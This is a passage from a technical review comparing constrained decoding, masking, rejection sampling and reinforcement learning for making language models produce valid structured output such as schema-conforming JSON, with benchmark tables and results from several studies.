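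The correction is reliable only with enough particles. With ten, there is a 35% chance that none begins with B (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), and reweighting cannot restore an opening that no particle has. The number required depends on how closely the proposal matches the gold distribution, so Dang and colleagues designed two better proposals. One uses their mask that respects the token limit, and the other blends the language model's probabilities with those of a hidden Markov model that accounts for the constraint, much as Ctrl-G does.

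They tested these proposals with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from Spider, the database-query benchmark. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result.

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Masking within the token limit | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

The better proposals gained 1.4 to 2.5 points with four or eight particles, but did slightly worse with one because there was nothing to resample. Adding particles produced most of the improvement, even with ordinary masking.

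### Drafting before constraining

Reddy and colleagues reduce the distortion by letting the model write a free draft first. In a second pass, the model reads the question and the draft and writes the final answer under the mask. A model that would normally begin with "Ok" can now copy the draft's answer into the required format, so it gives more probability to the tokens the format allows. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average α rose from 0.46 to 0.82 on mathematics problems.

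In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only the answer in JSON. With masking alone, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14.

The table shows the percentage of answers on GSM8K that were both correct and valid.

| Model | Masking alone | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.24 | 39.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.36 | 73.92 |
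| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.24 | 84.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.58 | 91.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.89 | 83.02 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.43 | 95.15 |

With masking alone, the models could still reason, because the JSON format included a list of steps before the answer. The draft let them reason outside JSON and gave them more tokens, but the extra tokens do not explain the whole gain. When both methods had the same total of 900 tokens on MATH500, a harder set of problems, the 1B model still scored 15.8% with a draft and 6.4% without.

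The final answer depends heavily on the draft. Across four models on MATH500, the final answer was correct at most 3.3% of the time when the draft was wrong and 73% to 84% of the time when the draft was correct. The second pass therefore still turned many correct drafts into wrong answers.

### Models that fill several positions at once

Masking relies on the model writing from left to right, but diffusion language models start with blank positions and fill in several at a time. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) uses decimal numbers to illustrate the resulting problem. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a point is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills the positions independently can write the invalid "..".

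Their method uses the automaton to draw tokens for all the positions together from the valid combinations. On BFCL-Live, a test of function calling, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always chose its most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. The method added less than 5% to the running time. It draws exactly from the constrained distribution within each round of filling, but this does not make the finished texts follow the gold distribution.

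### Speed and computing costs

Dang and colleagues measured the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 GPU, relative to unconstrained generation:

| Method | Relative time per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 1.08 |
| Masking within the token limit | 1.10 |
| Hidden Markov model with 1,024 states | 3.11 |
| Hidden Markov model with 4,096 states | 4.87 |
| Hidden Markov model with 16,384 states | 10.2 |

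A better proposal can therefore reduce the number of particles needed without saving time. On function calls in JSON, the largest hidden Markov model reached 70.5% accuracy with four particles, above the 69.7% that ordinary masking reached with 16, but each token took more than nine times as long. The smallest hidden Markov model reached 71.5% with 16 particles. Generating samples for a hidden Markov model took about two GPU-hours, and training it took up to three more. A developer has to do this only once for each language model.

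Masking does not have low overhead in every system. In Reddy and colleagues' tests on 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B took 0.15 minutes without constraints and 1.57 minutes with masking, though differences in answer length may explain part of this tenfold gap. Adding a draft raised the time to 1.78 minutes, 13% more than masking alone. For the 1B model, the draft added 36%.

### Does enforcing a format harm reasoning?

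Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reasoned less accurately when they had to use a fixed format. The company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. Researchers still disagree about whether the drop in accuracy comes from asking for the format in the prompt or from the mask.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the mask, as does *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which found that the loss varied greatly between models. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute it to the prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

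| Experiment | Asking for the format | Adding the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, six models, MATH500 | −0.2 to −5.2 | −9.4 to −27.6 |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | small or positive | −1.2 |
| The same, gpt-oss-20b | small or positive | −4.4 |
| The same, Llama 3.1 8B | small or positive | −25.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, average of six open models | −3.9 | −1.6 |

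Part of the disagreement probably comes from how answers are scored. Masking gives a valid text its base probability divided by the product of the α values at each step. No α exceeds 1, so masking never makes a valid text less likely for the same model and prompt. If the correct answer in the A and B example is the valid text that starts with B, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, still far below the 91% it has in the gold distribution. With ordinary sampling and enough tokens, masking can therefore lower accuracy only if the scorer also accepts answers that break the format.

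Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a version of this result for final answers that follow a fixed piece of reasoning, provided the mask permits the correct answer. In their experiments with 11 open models, masking matched or beat unconstrained generation when the prompt and the required format stayed the same. For example, on a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, masking raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% when a second model extracted the answer from Qwen3-1.7B's free reasoning. The mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters, so it provided information about the answer as well as the format.

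Reddy and colleagues' results mostly fit this explanation. The large losses in the table come from a comparison that scored only whether the answer was correct. When an answer also had to be valid JSON, adding the mask changed each model's score on MATH500 by at most 3.4 points. The 14B model, for example, scored 47.0% with the prompt alone and 47.6% with the mask. Some other results did not fit, such as the same model's drop from 91.1% to 86.4% on GSM8K. The mathematical argument does not cover greedy decoding or texts cut short by a token limit, so a mask can still do harm in practice.

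A developer who needs valid JSON therefore usually loses little by adding a mask while keeping the prompt the same. Making the model reason inside the JSON can lower its score much more. With masking in both cases, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.0% on the last-letters task when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 91.6% when it reasoned freely and a second model put the answer into JSON. Qwen3-8B was an exception and scored higher inside JSON, with 78.4% against 73.5%.

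Stronger models often lose less performance when they have to follow a format. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss from requesting a format in three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the difference to spare capacity, since a model working near its limit has less left for handling the format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without structured output, while a smaller Haiku model lost 36 points. On harder competition mathematics, even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to use JSON.

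Some masks can also sharply reduce a capable model's performance. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 2.7 points when Lee and colleagues asked for XML, another structured format, and by 59.4 points when they enforced it with a mask. Enforcing JSON did not cause a comparable drop.

Both sides of the dispute recommend letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by reformatting an unconstrained answer in a second pass or by turning on the model's hidden reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation. It leaves the reasoning unmasked and applies the mask only to the final answer, all in a single pass, and it added fewer than 15 tokens per response.

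## Does reinforcement learning make JSON and other structured output reliable?

Reinforcement learning makes structured output much more reliable, but far from perfect. In published experiments with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, about 10% to 30% of outputs still broke the required structure after training. Constrained decoding prevents nearly all such errors if the decoder fully supports the schema, but decoders often don't fully support complicated schemas. Neither method ensures that the values in the document are correct.

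### Syntax, schema and content

Suppose an invoice shows a total of $120, and a schema requires one field, "total", whose value must be a number. A model can make three kinds of mistake:

- `{"total": 120` has no closing brace, so it isn't valid JSON and no standard parser can read it.
- `{"total": "120"}` is valid JSON, but the quotation marks turn the number into text, which breaks the schema.
- `{"total": 210}` matches the schema, but the amount is wrong.

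A parser catches the missing brace, and a schema validator catches the number in quotation marks. Catching the wrong amount requires the invoice itself. The two approaches therefore help to different degrees:

| | Constrained decoding | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | Guaranteed if the output is complete | Large improvement |
| Conformity to the schema | Guaranteed for the rules that the decoder enforces | Large improvement |
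| Correct content | Little direct effect | Improvement if the reward measures it |

### OpenAI's 93% and 100%

The best-known comparison of training and enforcement comes from OpenAI's August 2024 launch of Structured Outputs, a feature that makes a model's response match a schema the developer supplies. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more likely but did not enforce any particular schema.

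According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the company trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas. That version scored 93% on OpenAI's own benchmark, while a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored below 40%. OpenAI did not say whether the training used reinforcement learning.

The company considered 93% too low for robust applications, so it added constrained decoding, and the score rose to 100%. The service converts each schema into a context-free grammar and uses it to mask invalid tokens. At launch, this conversion usually delayed the first request with a new schema by less than 10 seconds, though a complex schema could take up to a minute. The service reused the result for later requests with the same schema.

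OpenAI did not give the number of test cases, and a perfect score on its own could hide a small failure rate. The stronger assurance comes from the mask, and OpenAI listed several exceptions to it:

- The model can refuse an unsafe request, in which case the response contains a refusal instead of the document.
- The output can reach its token limit or another stopping condition before the document is complete.
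- The service supports only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas.
- If the model calls several functions at once, the calls may not match their schemas. Developers could turn this option off.
- The values inside a valid document can still be wrong, such as a mistaken step in an equation.

### Designing a reward for structure

Supervised training requires examples of correct output, which are scarce for complicated schemas. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas from public sources. They tried to produce matching documents with automatic generators and prompted language models, but neither method worked at scale. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model generates its own attempts and training only requires a validator to score them.

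A pass/fail reward provides little information when one misplaced comma makes a long document fail, so Lu, Li and colleagues gave partial credit for the share of tokens that were correct. If the parser hit an error, their program split the text there and checked the rest separately. A learned reward model supplied a second score.

They also taught the policy to plan by writing a comment before each field about the structure it was about to produce. The validator ignored these comments. In a short experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a pass/fail reward alone raised the average score on their benchmark from 28.5% to 31.2%. Partial credit raised it to 35.6%, and planning comments with a pass/fail reward raised it to 44.9%.

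Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to write recipes in JSON. Their reward combined five scores. Valid JSON and the presence of every required field each had a weight of 1, overlap with a reference recipe and standard formatting each had 0.5, and a length penalty had 0.1.

They then removed some of these scores to see what each contributed. Without the score for valid JSON, the share of valid outputs fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Without the score for required fields, 90.5% of outputs were still valid JSON, but structural accuracy, which also depends on those fields, fell from 89.7% to 45.6%.

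Even a well-designed reward helps little if the policy almost never earns it. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes training a base model to build a small database and look up facts in it. With reinforcement learning and format rewards alone, the model struggled to write valid records and relied on its own memory instead. Starting reinforcement learning from an early supervised checkpoint fixed this, and final performance was about the same as when starting from checkpoints with more supervised training.

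### How often the trained models comply

Lu, Li and colleagues tested their models on 3,746 schemas held out from training. One task required only a document that matched a complex schema. Another added a format rule written in ordinary language inside the schema, such as a request for a strong password. A third required the model to insert a given string full of special characters that need backslashes in JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs from Llama 3.1 8B.

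| Task | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex schema | 64.3 | 74.6 | 90.5 |
| Format rule in words | 33.1 | 46.6 | 78.7 |
| Special characters | 12.0 | 60.6 | 69.9 |
| Average | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |

Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed supervised training. The trained model also beat GPT-4o, which averaged 61.1%, but still failed on about one document in five. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from 28.5% to 72.5%.

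Lu, Li and colleagues did not test constrained decoding on the same tasks. A mask that enforced every schema could have prevented nearly all the failures on the first task, but not those on the other two. In one example, the model had to write the words "penguin dog cat" in base64, an encoding that represents data as ordinary characters. The formal part of the schema required only a string, so a mask built from it would have allowed any text. Training can help a model follow such a rule because the reward can depend on requirements that the mask does not encode.

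Reliability depends heavily on how difficult the schemas are. *DACA-GRPO* (Karimi Monsefi, Culver and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. On an older benchmark with shallow schemas, training raised the model's compliance rate from 88%–96% to nearly 100%.

They therefore built a harder test from real schemas on GitHub. They had GPT-5 write realistic scenarios for each schema along with a matching document, and kept only the documents that passed validation. The table shows how often LLaDA-8B's output matched the schema. Diffu-GRPO and wd1 are existing methods that adapt GRPO to diffusion models.

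| Training | Diffu-GRPO | wd1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.55% | 60.55% |
| Existing method | 69.44% | 72.57% |
| With better probability estimates | 79.20% | 85.71% |
| With DACA-GRPO | 81.10% | 85.18% |

DACA-GRPO changes the existing methods in two ways. First, it gives more weight to tokens that the model filled in at important steps, whereas existing methods apply the same advantage to every token. It measures a step's importance by how much easier the remaining tokens became to predict. Second, it improves the estimate of an output's probability, which a diffusion model cannot calculate exactly. Existing methods hide the whole output and predict each token separately. DACA-GRPO also makes predictions with most of the output visible, so its estimate reflects how the tokens depend on one another.

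In the Diffu-GRPO runs, these changes accounted for more than half of the total improvement, so the choice of algorithm matters a lot. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues reported the best result from several settings, so the scores may be slightly inflated. At the highest score, 85.71%, one document in seven still broke its schema.

### Training and masking compared on one model

Hu and Wu's study is the most direct comparison because they tested a mask on the same model they trained. The mask came from Outlines, an open-source decoding tool. The content score combines a rating from GPT-4 Turbo and a measure of word overlap with a reference recipe.

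| Method | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| DPO | 88.4% | 82.5% | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| PPO | 91.5% | 89.1% | 84.2 | 90.4 |
| GRPO | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5 | 90.6 |
| Mask | 100.0% | 99.8% | 79.5 | 15.2 |

After GRPO training, about one output in 13 was still invalid JSON. The mask eliminated invalid JSON but produced slightly worse content than supervised training. GRPO produced the best content of the three, probably because part of its reward measured overlap with the reference recipe.

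On two other tasks, GRPO produced valid JSON 88.9% of the time for mathematics answers and 94.5% of the time for function calls. Some caution is warranted because the paper is inconsistent in places. For example, Hu and Wu describe running PPO with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but later list it among the comparisons they lacked.

A validity rate also depends on what the receiving software accepts around the JSON. Chat models often wrap JSON in a code fence, a pair of markers that makes a chat window display the text as code. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer school mathematics problems in JSON. It solved 95.7% of the problems but put every answer in a code fence, so their strict parser rejected every answer. A short script that removes the fence would have fixed this without any training.

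The reward also has to match the format the software expects. Hu and Wu gave extra reward for a code fence, and Karimi Monsefi and colleagues gave credit for matching the schema only if the JSON was inside one. Their policies therefore learned to add the fence, which would make every output fail in a program that expects bare JSON.

### Schemas that decoders do not support

A mask can enforce a schema only to the extent that the decoder supports it. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six decoding systems on nearly 10,000 real schemas, including function definitions, configuration files and schemas from public GitHub projects. They recorded whether each system accepted each schema without an error and whether the resulting document was valid.

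The table gives both results as a percentage of all schemas in an easy collection and a hard one. It omits Gemini, which supported less than 1% of the hard collection.

| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
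| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |

OpenAI's service produced a valid document for essentially every hard schema it accepted, but it accepted only 9% of them. The company's perfect score is therefore little evidence of how it would handle the many schemas it did not support. The open-source systems accepted far more schemas but often failed to produce a valid document. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so their results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

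Time limits caused some of the failures. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare each schema and 40 seconds to generate the document, and Outlines often needed longer for schemas with long lists or many permitted values.

Other failures occurred because the decoder enforced the wrong rule, which blocked valid documents or let invalid ones through. Geng and colleagues checked for both errors using the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar let invalid documents through in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

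Rejecting a schema is usually the safer failure because the developer finds out immediately. If the decoder silently ignores a rule, compliance with that rule depends entirely on the model. Reward training helps here, and so does running an ordinary schema validator on the finished document. These decoders have probably improved since early 2025, but developers should still test whether their decoder enforces every feature their schema uses.

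The speed of masking also varies widely between decoders. In Hu and Wu's test, masking cut generation speed to a sixth. Geng and colleagues found that Outlines took about 30 milliseconds per token on function calls, roughly twice as long as generation without a mask, plus 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, less than half the time without a mask. It saves time by inserting text directly wherever the schema leaves only one option, such as the name of a required field.

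### Requests without a formal schema

A decoder needs a formal schema, but people often describe the format they want in ordinary language. Liquid AI's *IFStruct*, a benchmark released in June 2026, tests how well a model follows such descriptions without a mask. One prompt requires exactly three poetry anthologies, each with a title, an editor and three or four poems, and specifies the fields for each poem.

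The prompts present the format in many ways, including lists, tables, annotated examples and formal schemas. A language model rewrote half of them in a conversational style, and in some of these the imaginary user changes their mind before settling on the final format. Answers must be in JSON or YAML, another text format for structured data. Some prompts require a code fence, and others forbid one.

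Liquid AI samples one answer to each of the 2,000 prompts, and a program checks it. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement, including having the right number of items, the right type for each value and no extra fields. The table gives the pass rates of several models.

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B-it | 95.90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.75% |
| LFM2.5-350M after GRPO | 44.90% |
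| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.25% |
| LFM2.5-350M before GRPO | 21.10% |

After GRPO training, Liquid AI's own 350-million-parameter model, LFM2.5-350M, overtook a model more than ten times its size. The training prompts were separate from the test prompts but of the same kind. LFM2.5-350M still failed more than half the time, and some larger models did much better without this training.

Some of the skill transferred to other tests. The model's score rose from 56.07 to 68.00 on a benchmark for extracting structured data from text, but only from 43.80 to 45.99 on StructEval, which covers a wider range of formats. The company tested its own model on its own benchmark, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

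A developer could also have a language model translate the user's description into a formal schema and then apply a mask. This would guarantee that the output matches the schema, but the translation could be wrong.

### Getting the values right

IFStruct does not check content. If a prompt asks for ten lines of poetry, an answer that doesn't meet that request can still pass, as long as the poem is in the right field. Liquid AI therefore advises developers who train on the benchmark to add a measure of quality to the reward, such as a score from a language-model judge.

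A reward that compares fields with a reference answer measures content directly. In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to read a document and fill in a blank schema. Their intended use was manufacturing records, where a missing or misplaced field can break regulatory rules. One part of the reward averaged the share of fields that matched the reference and how close the answer's length was to the reference's. Under this part, invalid JSON earned nothing, but valid JSON of the right length earned 0.5 even if every value was wrong. A second part checked whether the model separated its reasoning from its answer.

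On a test of 6,500 documents, the model filled in an average of 62.4% of fields correctly, compared with 41.4% for the original 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 and 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Agarwal and colleagues followed GRPO with supervised training on 10,000 worked examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Training mainly on structure did much less for content. Lu, Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary questions that it had to answer in JSON:

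| Test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.9 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 85.6 | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.8 | 67.0 | 70.7 |

Reinforcement learning changed these scores by no more than about five points, while supervised training substantially lowered the MATH-500 score. The benefit was larger on function calls, where a badly formed call fails even if the model understood the request. On BFCL-Live, the model's score rose from 24.1% to 52.7% with supervised training and to 70.1% with reinforcement learning. However, the 3-billion-parameter version scored higher with supervised training (64.1%) than with reinforcement learning (57.0%).

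Evidence on how masks affect content looks contradictory. When Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in JSON, accuracy rose from 80.1% without a mask to between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the decoder. On the same benchmark, Galeone and colleagues found that only 15% to 52% of masked answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were both correct and valid.

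The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Geng and colleagues used prompts adapted from earlier work on structured answers, whereas Galeone and colleagues applied the mask without telling the model what format to use. In that setup, more than half of Gemma 2 9B's outputs were exact duplicates. Adding a basic prompt helped two of the three models and hurt the third, but that prompt didn't specify the format either.

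Galeone and colleagues were promoting an alternative, a program that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to analyze a model's mistakes and rewrite its instructions. With the improved instructions and no mask, 84% to 87% of the answers were correct and valid. Their experiment is good evidence that a mask cannot replace clear instructions, but weak evidence against using both. It also shows that a better prompt can sometimes improve results a great deal without any training.

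## What is gained by combining reward training with enforcement?

Combining reward training with enforcement can guarantee that every released output passes the check, with fewer attempts than enforcement alone would take. Training makes valid outputs more likely, and a filter or mask at generation time excludes invalid ones. The guarantee comes entirely from the enforcement. Training also affects the quality of the valid outputs.

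### The arithmetic of retries

The simplest combination is rejection sampling, in which a program draws outputs from the trained policy until one passes the verifier and returns only that one. If the policy's satisfaction rate is s, this takes 1/s attempts on average. Suppose the policy fails 7% of the time, like the version of GPT-4o that scored 93% on OpenAI's schema test before OpenAI added a mask. The chance that three independent attempts all fail is

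0.07³ = 0.000343, or about 0.034%

| Satisfaction rate | Average attempts until a pass | Chance that three attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 435 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 12.5% |
| 93% | 1.08 | 0.034% |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.0001% |

Training that raises the share of outputs meeting the constraint from 50% to 93% nearly halves the average number of attempts and makes three failures in a row about 360 times less likely. Even so, at a million requests a day, all three attempts would fail on about 343 requests daily.

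These figures assume that every prompt has the same failure rate. Suppose instead that the policy always fails on 5% of prompts and fails 2.1% of the time on the others. The average failure rate is still 7%, but all three attempts fail on about 5% of prompts, nearly 150 times the rate the formula gives.

Failures cluster in this way because the same difficulty is present in every attempt. In an example from *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), a schema required identifiers to begin with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model wrote "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name was a street address. A retry starts from the same address, so it is likely to repeat the mistake.

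Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the effect with Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average over all problems fell much more slowly because the models had extremely low success rates on some problems. For example, if success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average chance that k attempts all fail would be 1/(k + 1). After ten attempts, that chance would be 9%, compared with 0.1% if every problem had a success rate of 50%.

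Verma measured retries on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each run had three steps, and each step's prompt included a schema. When a response failed validation, the program sent the model the error message and allowed up to three more attempts. On the first attempt, 75.7% of responses passed, and 948 of the 973 runs eventually finished.

The other 25 runs each used up all four attempts at one step. If failures had been independent and occurred at the average first-attempt rate, this would have happened at only about 10 of the 2,896 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 runs, and in all 24 the same field exceeded its length limit on every attempt.

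The error messages may have made this worse. Haiku 4.5 put every first attempt in a code fence, so the validator reported invalid JSON and did not check the length limit. In 23 of the 24 steps, only one error message was about the limit before the attempts ran out. Verma suggests removing the fence before validation so that the message shows the underlying violation, but did not test this.

Error messages do not always help. In a set of interactive search tasks, *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that sampling again worked better than showing the model the error message, because models often repeated the invalid request after seeing the message.

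### When every attempt fails

A system with a limited number of attempts needs a rule for what to do when they run out. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that rejection sampling has no guaranteed bound on how many outputs it must discard before it finds a valid one. Without a limit, sampling would never end on a prompt where the policy cannot satisfy the constraint.

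Returning the last failed attempt would break the guarantee. The system can instead return an error that the receiving software recognizes, hand the request to a person, or use a prewritten response known to meet the constraint. If a mask can express the constraint, the system can also switch to constrained decoding. The right choice depends on the task, since a chatbot with a banned word can fall back on a stock apology, but a payment system should not send a stock payment order. Rejection sampling therefore guarantees that every released output meets the constraint, but not that every request gets a useful output.

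Repeated failures can also reveal a badly chosen constraint. In Verma's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded length limits 18 times, often only slightly, as with 270 characters in a field limited to 250. When Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits, all 18 passed. A developer who controls the schema can raise the limits, unless another system needs the shorter text.

### How GUARD trains a policy for rejection sampling

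Rejection sampling needs the most retries when the base model rarely satisfies the constraint. Kim and colleagues designed GUARD for this situation. It trains a policy to approximate the gold distribution, which is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that satisfy the constraint, and then applies rejection sampling to the policy's outputs. Their Theorem 1 implies that training cannot always reproduce the gold distribution exactly, so GUARD relies on rejection sampling to guarantee that its outputs satisfy the constraint.

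The training method is distributional policy gradient (DPG), the form of distribution matching that Khalifa and colleagues tested on GPT-2. It multiplies the update for each sampled text y by

weight = g(y) / π(y)

where g is the gold distribution and π is the policy. Failing texts therefore have a weight of zero, and the strongest updates go to valid texts that the policy neglects.

When training starts from the base model and the required word is "amazing", about 434 of every 435 samples have a weight of zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this slow start by using a prompt:

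1. They add an instruction to include "amazing" to the base model's input, sample 10,000 texts and keep those that pass.
2. They fine-tune the policy on these texts, so that it writes the word more often without the instruction.
3. The policy writes new texts without the instruction, and DPG updates it using the weights.
4. After training, a program draws texts from the policy until one passes, and returns that text.

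The third step is necessary because prompting produces an unnatural sample. The prompted texts usually had "amazing" near the beginning and said little about any specific subject, while in the gold distribution the word appears throughout the text. DPG corrects this by giving low weights to the kinds of text the policy overproduces.

Supervised training on filtered texts has no such correction. It also wastes more samples, since only about 1,840 of 800,000 texts from the base model would contain "amazing", while a growing share of the DPG policy's samples contain it.

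### Theorem 2: distortion and sampling cost

Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows how the quality of the trained policy affects the filtered output. Let s be the policy's satisfaction rate and g′ the distribution of texts that pass the filter. Then

KL(g ‖ π) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log s

The left side is the gold distribution's divergence from the trained policy. KL(g ‖ g′) is the distortion that remains after filtering, and −log s measures how much sampling is needed, since the average number of draws is 1/s.

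The proof takes only a few lines. Filtering discards the failing texts and rescales the rest, so g′(y) = π(y) / s for every passing text. It follows that

log(g(y) / π(y)) = log(g(y) / g′(y)) − log s

Averaging both sides over texts from the gold distribution gives the theorem. Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing the total divergence lowers the upper bound on both the distortion and the cost.

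The table applies the theorem to three ways of guaranteeing the word "amazing". The GUARD row assumes that the distortion and the satisfaction rate reported by Kim and colleagues come from the same training run.

| Method | Distortion | Sampling cost, −log s | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling from the base model | 0 | 6.07 | 435 |
| Forcing the word in as the last token if it is missing | 6.06 | 0 | 1 |
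| GUARD | 0.63 | 0.88 | 2.4 |

GUARD accepts a small distortion in return for a very large saving in draws.

A developer can reduce the remaining distortion by also rejecting some valid texts that the policy overproduces. In a test that started from a less accurate policy, Kim and colleagues halved an approximate measure of the distortion by doing 1.36 times as much sampling. Reducing it by 90% took almost ten times as much.

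### GUARD's two experiments

In the "amazing" experiment, training with 800,000 samples raised Gemma-2B's satisfaction rate from 0.0023 to 0.416. The other experiment used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short everyday stories. The model had to continue a negative two-sentence opening and end with a sentence that a sentiment classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity. Its satisfaction rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

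The table also gives Self-BLEU-5, on which a lower score means more variety.

| | "Amazing" | Positive ending |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rate before training | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| Satisfaction rate after training | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Average draws after training | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Self-BLEU-5, gold distribution | 0.032 | 0.337 |
| Self-BLEU-5, GUARD | 0.040 | 0.344 |
| Self-BLEU-5, prompt and filter without training | 0.156 | 0.554 |

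GUARD's filtered texts were almost as varied as the gold distribution and much more varied than those from a prompted model. Without the filter, most of the trained policies' outputs still violated the constraint: 58% in the "amazing" experiment and 69% in the story experiment. A system limited to three draws would therefore find no valid text about 20% of the time for "amazing" and 33% of the time for the stories. To reduce that risk to one in a million, it would need to allow 26 draws for "amazing" and 38 for the stories.

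Training reduces the total number of samples only if the developer needs many texts. In the "amazing" experiment, GUARD saves about 433 draws per accepted text, so it makes up for the 800,000 training samples after roughly 1,850 texts, ignoring the computation used for the updates. The developer would have to train again for a new required word.

Both base models are small and old. For a single reply from a current chat model, stating the requirement in the prompt and checking the result would usually be enough. GUARD is more useful when the developer needs many varied texts that satisfy an unusual constraint.

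The filter would also guarantee compliance if the policy came from ordinary reward training, but retries might be less productive. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that ordinary reward training concentrates the policy on a few kinds of correct output, so additional samples are less likely to contain something new. They tested an adjustable version of DPG on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This version raises the weight g(y)/π(y) to the power 1 − α, up to a set maximum. When α is 0, the method is close to GUARD's training. As α approaches 1, all passing texts get nearly equal weight, as they do with a pass/fail reward.

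High values of α gave the best chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, and low values gave the best chance of finding at least one proof in 256 attempts. A developer should therefore choose α based on whether they can run one or two attempts per theorem or hundreds.

### Fewer rejections without training

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) makes rejection sampling more efficient without changing the model. Its method, CARS, records openings that cannot lead to a valid text and never samples them again. Suppose the model must write sums such as "1+0+1" and produces "0++". CARS blocks that opening and every other invalid token the model could have chosen along the way, such as a plus sign at the start. It then lowers the probability of the earlier tokens to account for the blocked continuations. Accepted texts therefore follow the gold distribution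 exactly, unlike those produced by ordinary masking.

In some tests of writing input files for database software, a simpler method that blocked only the failed openings still rejected more than 99% of samples after 1,000 draws. CARS lowered the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 draws. But its record of blocked openings applies to only one prompt, so CARS mainly helps when a developer needs many outputs from the same prompt. Reward training can improve results across many prompts.

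### Training under a mask with GrammarRL

Combining training with a mask has a different purpose. The mask already makes the output valid, so the training can concentrate on content. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, do this without any correct answers to learn from:

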